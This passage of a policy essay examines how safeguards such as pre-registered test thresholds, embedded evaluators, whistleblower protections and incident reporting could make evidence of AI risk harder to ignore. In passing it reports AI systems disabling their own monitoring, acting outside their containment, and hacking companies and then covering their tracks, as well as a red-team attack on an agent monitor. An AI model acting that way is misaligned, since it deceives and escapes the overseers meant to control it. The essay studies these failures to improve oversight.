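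Delay also affects what governments will know later, because the postponed duties include risk assessments and record-keeping, which would have produced evidence about how the AI systems they cover behave. In a February 2025 comparison, Casper and colleagues found that the EU had fully adopted nine of their 15 goals, China three and the US federal government one. The count included laws that had passed but did not yet apply, which raised the EU's total, and excluded US state laws.

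China's government is also relying heavily on AI for economic growth, yet in November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning of its dangers. The essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. In September, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) had contrasted Trump's wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" with the position of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

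A warning from a body with a stake in growth is more informative than one from a body whose job is to warn. But alarm would serve other interests of the Chinese Communist Party. Fear of runaway AI helps to justify the control it wants over China's technology companies. China is also behind in AI, so it would gain if that fear persuaded American labs to slow down. Sacks has much the same suspicions about Anthropic, and in both cases they are little evidence of whether the warning is sincere.

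The essay also bears on Sacks's claim that China is clearly not going to stop. If Chinese leaders share the worry, an agreement to slow down together may be easier to reach than he assumes. But the essay is not a commitment, and China's planning agency has so far promised faster legislation and new safety standards without giving up the AI race. It would be a clearer sign if Chinese regulators held back a leading Chinese model over a safety concern, as Washington did with Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

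## Measures meant to make evidence harder to ignore

Washington held back Mythos 5 and Fable 5 only after Amazon and other companies had warned officials that people could bypass the models' safeguards. Regulators can't count on receiving such warnings. Reformers have proposed several ways to make evidence harder to ignore, but a remedy for one failure may do nothing about another. In the invented launch, where a model switched off its monitoring program in 14 of 200 tasks, a whistleblower law might help if the manager hid the result, but it wouldn't help if she and all her colleagues believed the test was broken.

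| What went wrong | Remedies that address it |
|---|---|
| The manager explains the result away | A limit fixed before the test, or a judge with no stake in the launch |
| The company hides the result | Outside evaluators, whistleblower protection, audits |
| The result never reaches the people in charge | Compulsory incident reports, a direct channel to the board |
| The test is too weak to settle anything | Better access for outside evaluators |

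### Thresholds fixed before a test

Agreeing on a limit before a test makes it harder to find fault with an unwelcome result. The invented company had such a limit, but the manager could override it, so someone other than the manager has to enforce it.

The best evidence on such measures comes from medicine. From about 2000, researchers running large American trials had to register their main outcome before seeing any results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Registration may not fully explain the drop, since medicine changed in other ways over the same decades. Registration also achieves little if nobody compares the published results with the plan.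 Goldacre and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, made this comparison for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes properly.

The rules also have to cover repeat tests. Suppose a model switches off its monitor in 3% of tasks, and a test of 200 tasks allows at most five failures. The model averages six failures per test, so it should fail, but by luck it would pass a single test 44% of the time. If a manager could run the test three times and keep the best result, the model would pass 83% of the time.

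Companies can change the limits they set for themselves. OpenAI rewrote its framework as its Astra model approached the top risk level, and Anthropic dropped its promise to stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. California's SB 53, an AI safety law in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and explain any important change to their safety plans within 30 days. This exposes changes to criticism but doesn't prevent companies from making them.

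Even a fixed limit may be hard to apply. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Its public risk report in August 2026 put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by TheZvi, thought in November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it.

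The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to two. When a measurement is this uncertain, the company needs to set both the limit and the burden of proof before it measures anything. A rule could apply unless the company shows that it is below the limit, or only once somebody shows that it is above. These two versions would give opposite answers here.

### Evaluators inside the labs

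Outsiders learned how the two August reports differed because METR had read both. In September Amodei promised that evaluators working inside Anthropic could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". According to sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication as of 5 October. The companies feared evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

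The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were closer to its promise. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR's team has roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. METR still can't access customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. Newer evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs approval to publish.

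One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*, which dates the report to 22 October. The exercise was useful but much narrower than employee-level access. The report came out about three weeks after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom says the company objected to how he communicated with METR.

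Giving reviewers more access has not always let the public see more. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company could have vetoed their review but removed nothing from it. METR had about 11 weeks with internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from that study.

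In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster. That worry is reasonable, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason. METR was allowed to describe what kinds of evidence were missing. A second evaluator with the same access could also check METR's interpretation without publishing the sensitive details. McCandlish also said that this study was separate from the new arrangement for embedded evaluators, so the study can't show how well that arrangement works.

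METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic at least twice. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR said the public August report understated how much progress had sped up. Access therefore seems to help outsiders correct a company's account of itself, though neither case shows that the company then acted differently.

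Evaluators also need companies to keep giving them access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and an evaluator that wants such access again has a reason not to offend them. METR takes no payment from these companies, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to evaluate it. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists financial independence from the company under review among the things that make an evaluator independent. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a second reason to hope the models are safe.

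An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the case for pooled funding. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly moved about half of 473 factories to a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund. The comparison with AI is also limited, because inspectors can check a pollution reading by measuring again, but no measurement gives the true risk from a new AI model.

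### Telling people about a conflict of interest

METR promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove. Readers can then decide how much to trust the evaluator, but disclosure can also make advice worse, as Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*.

In one experiment, students estimated the value of coins in jars. They saw the jars briefly from a distance and received written suggestions from advisers who had examined the jars closely. Students earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the student guessed accurately, but others earned more when the student guessed high. Only some of the students knew about this conflict of interest.

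| Adviser's pay depended on | Average suggestion | Average student guess |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate guess | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| A high guess, with the student unaware | about $20 | about $17 |
| A high guess, with the student told | about $24 | about $18 |

Students who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the advisers' extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected students to discount their advice, or because they felt it was acceptable to mislead a student who had been warned.

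Later research upheld the result but found that it depends on the setting. The same three researchers replicated it with house prices in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people could feel more pressure to follow an adviser who had disclosed a conflict of interest, even though they trusted the advice less. The pressure was weaker when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could change their minds later. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it usually avoided it.

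Disclosing an evaluator's conflict of interest is most useful before anyone hires the evaluator, while there is still time to choose another. A disclosure at the top of a safety report may do little to correct the report, and an evaluator who feels honest for having disclosed the conflict may take less care.

### Protecting people who report problems

Outside evaluators can miss things that employees know. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees who came forward under their own names, 82% lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or saw their duties change significantly. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government often shares recovered money with whistleblowers, and 14% elsewhere. Healthcare fraud may be easier for staff to spot, but the difference suggests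 that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents at frontier developers when they report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. These requirements could help prevent the kind of failure that led to the Challenger launch, when the engineers' warning stopped one level below the people who needed it.

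The law leaves out most staff, including an engineer on another team who discovers a problem by accident. It probably wouldn't protect the conversations with METR that OpenAI's dismissed researchers described, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more people. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect employees and contractors who report security flaws or violations of the law to their bosses, federal agencies or Congress. Neither measure offers whistleblowers a reward.

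Both also work only if someone inside the company believes something is wrong. They protect nobody if everyone there is in denial about the bad news, as in Bénabou's model.

### Incident reports and audits

Reporting laws require developers to disclose safety incidents even if no employee is willing to come forward. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, 2026). Fines reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is the first state law to require large frontier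 developers to have annual independent audits. The audits begin in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Officials can also ask companies for information without compelling them to provide it. In August Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic about hacking incidents involving its models. Casar (2026) complained in a follow-up letter that the company had not released its logs or fully answered most of his questions. One of them was how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside the computing environment meant to contain it.

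Even a legal duty might not have produced that number, because the definition of a reportable incident is narrow. In California, losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. If nobody is hurt, the incident may count only when the model has deceived its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks after hacking companies in the summer, according to KJZZ, so those break-ins might qualify, but a similar one without deceit might not. A reporting deadline also helps little until somebody recognises the incident, and OpenAI was slow to realise that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

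Fines of this size are unlikely to deter a frontier lab. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in about $1 million every eight minutes. The bad publicity from breaking a safety law would probably cost it more than the fine.

The laws guard better against concealment than against bias. SB 53 forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. A court could hardly punish every sincere mistake, but the exemption could also protect executives who have talked themselves into optimism for reasons that sound respectable. Delaney and colleagues also point out that California and New York require companies to follow their own safety plans but set no minimum standard for those plans. A lab could therefore pass an audit by following a plan that allowed almost anything. And if labs choose and pay their auditors, the auditors may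 be lenient, as those hired by factories in Gujarat were.

### Handing the judgement to AI

A company might ask an AI system to assess its safety tests because the system has no salary or shares to protect, but two 2026 studies give reasons for caution.

In 1,800 runs, *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* gave four AI agents the same invented data under different labels. In the medical task, 20,000 patient records contained evidence that an exposure raised the odds of throat cancer by 80% to 90%. The exposure was labeled as alcohol, labeled as a COVID-19 vaccine or left unnamed. The model GLM-5.2 concluded that the exposure caused cancer in every alcohol run, but in only 12% of vaccine runs. Telling it exactly what effect to measure, and which data came from after the exposure, raised the vaccine figure to 46%.

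A strong prior that vaccines don't cause throat cancer could explain this gap. The study therefore looked for evidence closer to motive by examining one mistake, adjusting for medical visits and medication that came after the exposure. In the first data set, this mistake hid a real danger, and GLM-5.2 made it in 72% of vaccine runs and 40% of alcohol runs. In a second data set, the mistake made a harmless exposure look dangerous, and GLM-5.2 made it in 20% of alcohol runs and no vaccine runs. A general tendency to use different methods for the two exposures should not have produced this reversal. According to the study, this is suggestive evidence of motivated reasoning. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never settled on the mistaken method for either label.

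*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested how an instruction to prioritize profitability affected AI models' responses to evidence of risk. Eight models reviewed documents from a fictional maker of cleaning products in 3,600 trials. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, while a safety coordinator offered reassurance. Each model did some trials with no stated objective and others with an extra paragraph that made profitability its main objective but also warned against missing serious risks. The models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of trials without the paragraph and 60.5% with it. With the paragraph, they also accepted the reassurance 6.8 percentage points more often and rated the same problems as less severe. They still acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of their written reasoning.

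The models differed widely. The profit instruction made OpenAI's o4-mini about 21 points more likely to accept the reassurance, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed. In a small follow-up, asking o4-mini to reason for longer reduced that increase to about 3 points. None of the models explained away an obvious emergency, so the effect seems to be limited to unclear cases. The eight models So tested are also well behind the best models of late 2026.

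The models were probably not just following instructions, So argues, because telling them to put safety first produced almost no change. But company policies in every version already told the models to report worrying safety trends, so another instruction to be careful may have added little.

Neither study asked AI systems to judge evidence about AI risk. A lab that used an AI system for this would probably write its instructions, and might mention the launch date in them. But an AI judge has an advantage over a manager, who would still remember the 14 failures when reading a report a second time. The AI can assess the same report twice without remembering the first time, so an evaluator could reverse the result, change the company's name or remove the business goals, and see whether the verdict on the method changed.

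### Guarding against exaggerated alarm

Reversing the result would also catch a judge, human or machine, who was too easily alarmed. Whistleblower laws and incident reports collect only bad news, so someone who read nothing else would get a one-sided view of the evidence. Labs could correct for this by publishing how many tests they ran and how many alerts turned out to be harmless, along with the incidents.

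Auditors may overstate risks if they expect more blame for missing a disaster than for delaying a safe product. When the lab pays them, they also have a reason to understate risks, but the two pressures may not cancel out. Random assignment and repeated measurements would help reduce both biases. METR's record is encouraging because METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but disputed the company's statements about the pace of research.

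A threshold restrains critics only if they have accepted it too. In the invented example, the launch manager and a campaigner who opposed the launch could both agree in writing to the limit of five failures before the test. Neither could then dismiss an unwelcome result, whether 14 failures or two, by calling the test unrealistic. The sceptics and worried experts who spent eight weeks arguing about AI catastrophe did something similar when they looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. Most of the process rules that Casper and colleagues proposed make developers produce evidence but don't require anyone to say beforehand what would reassure them.
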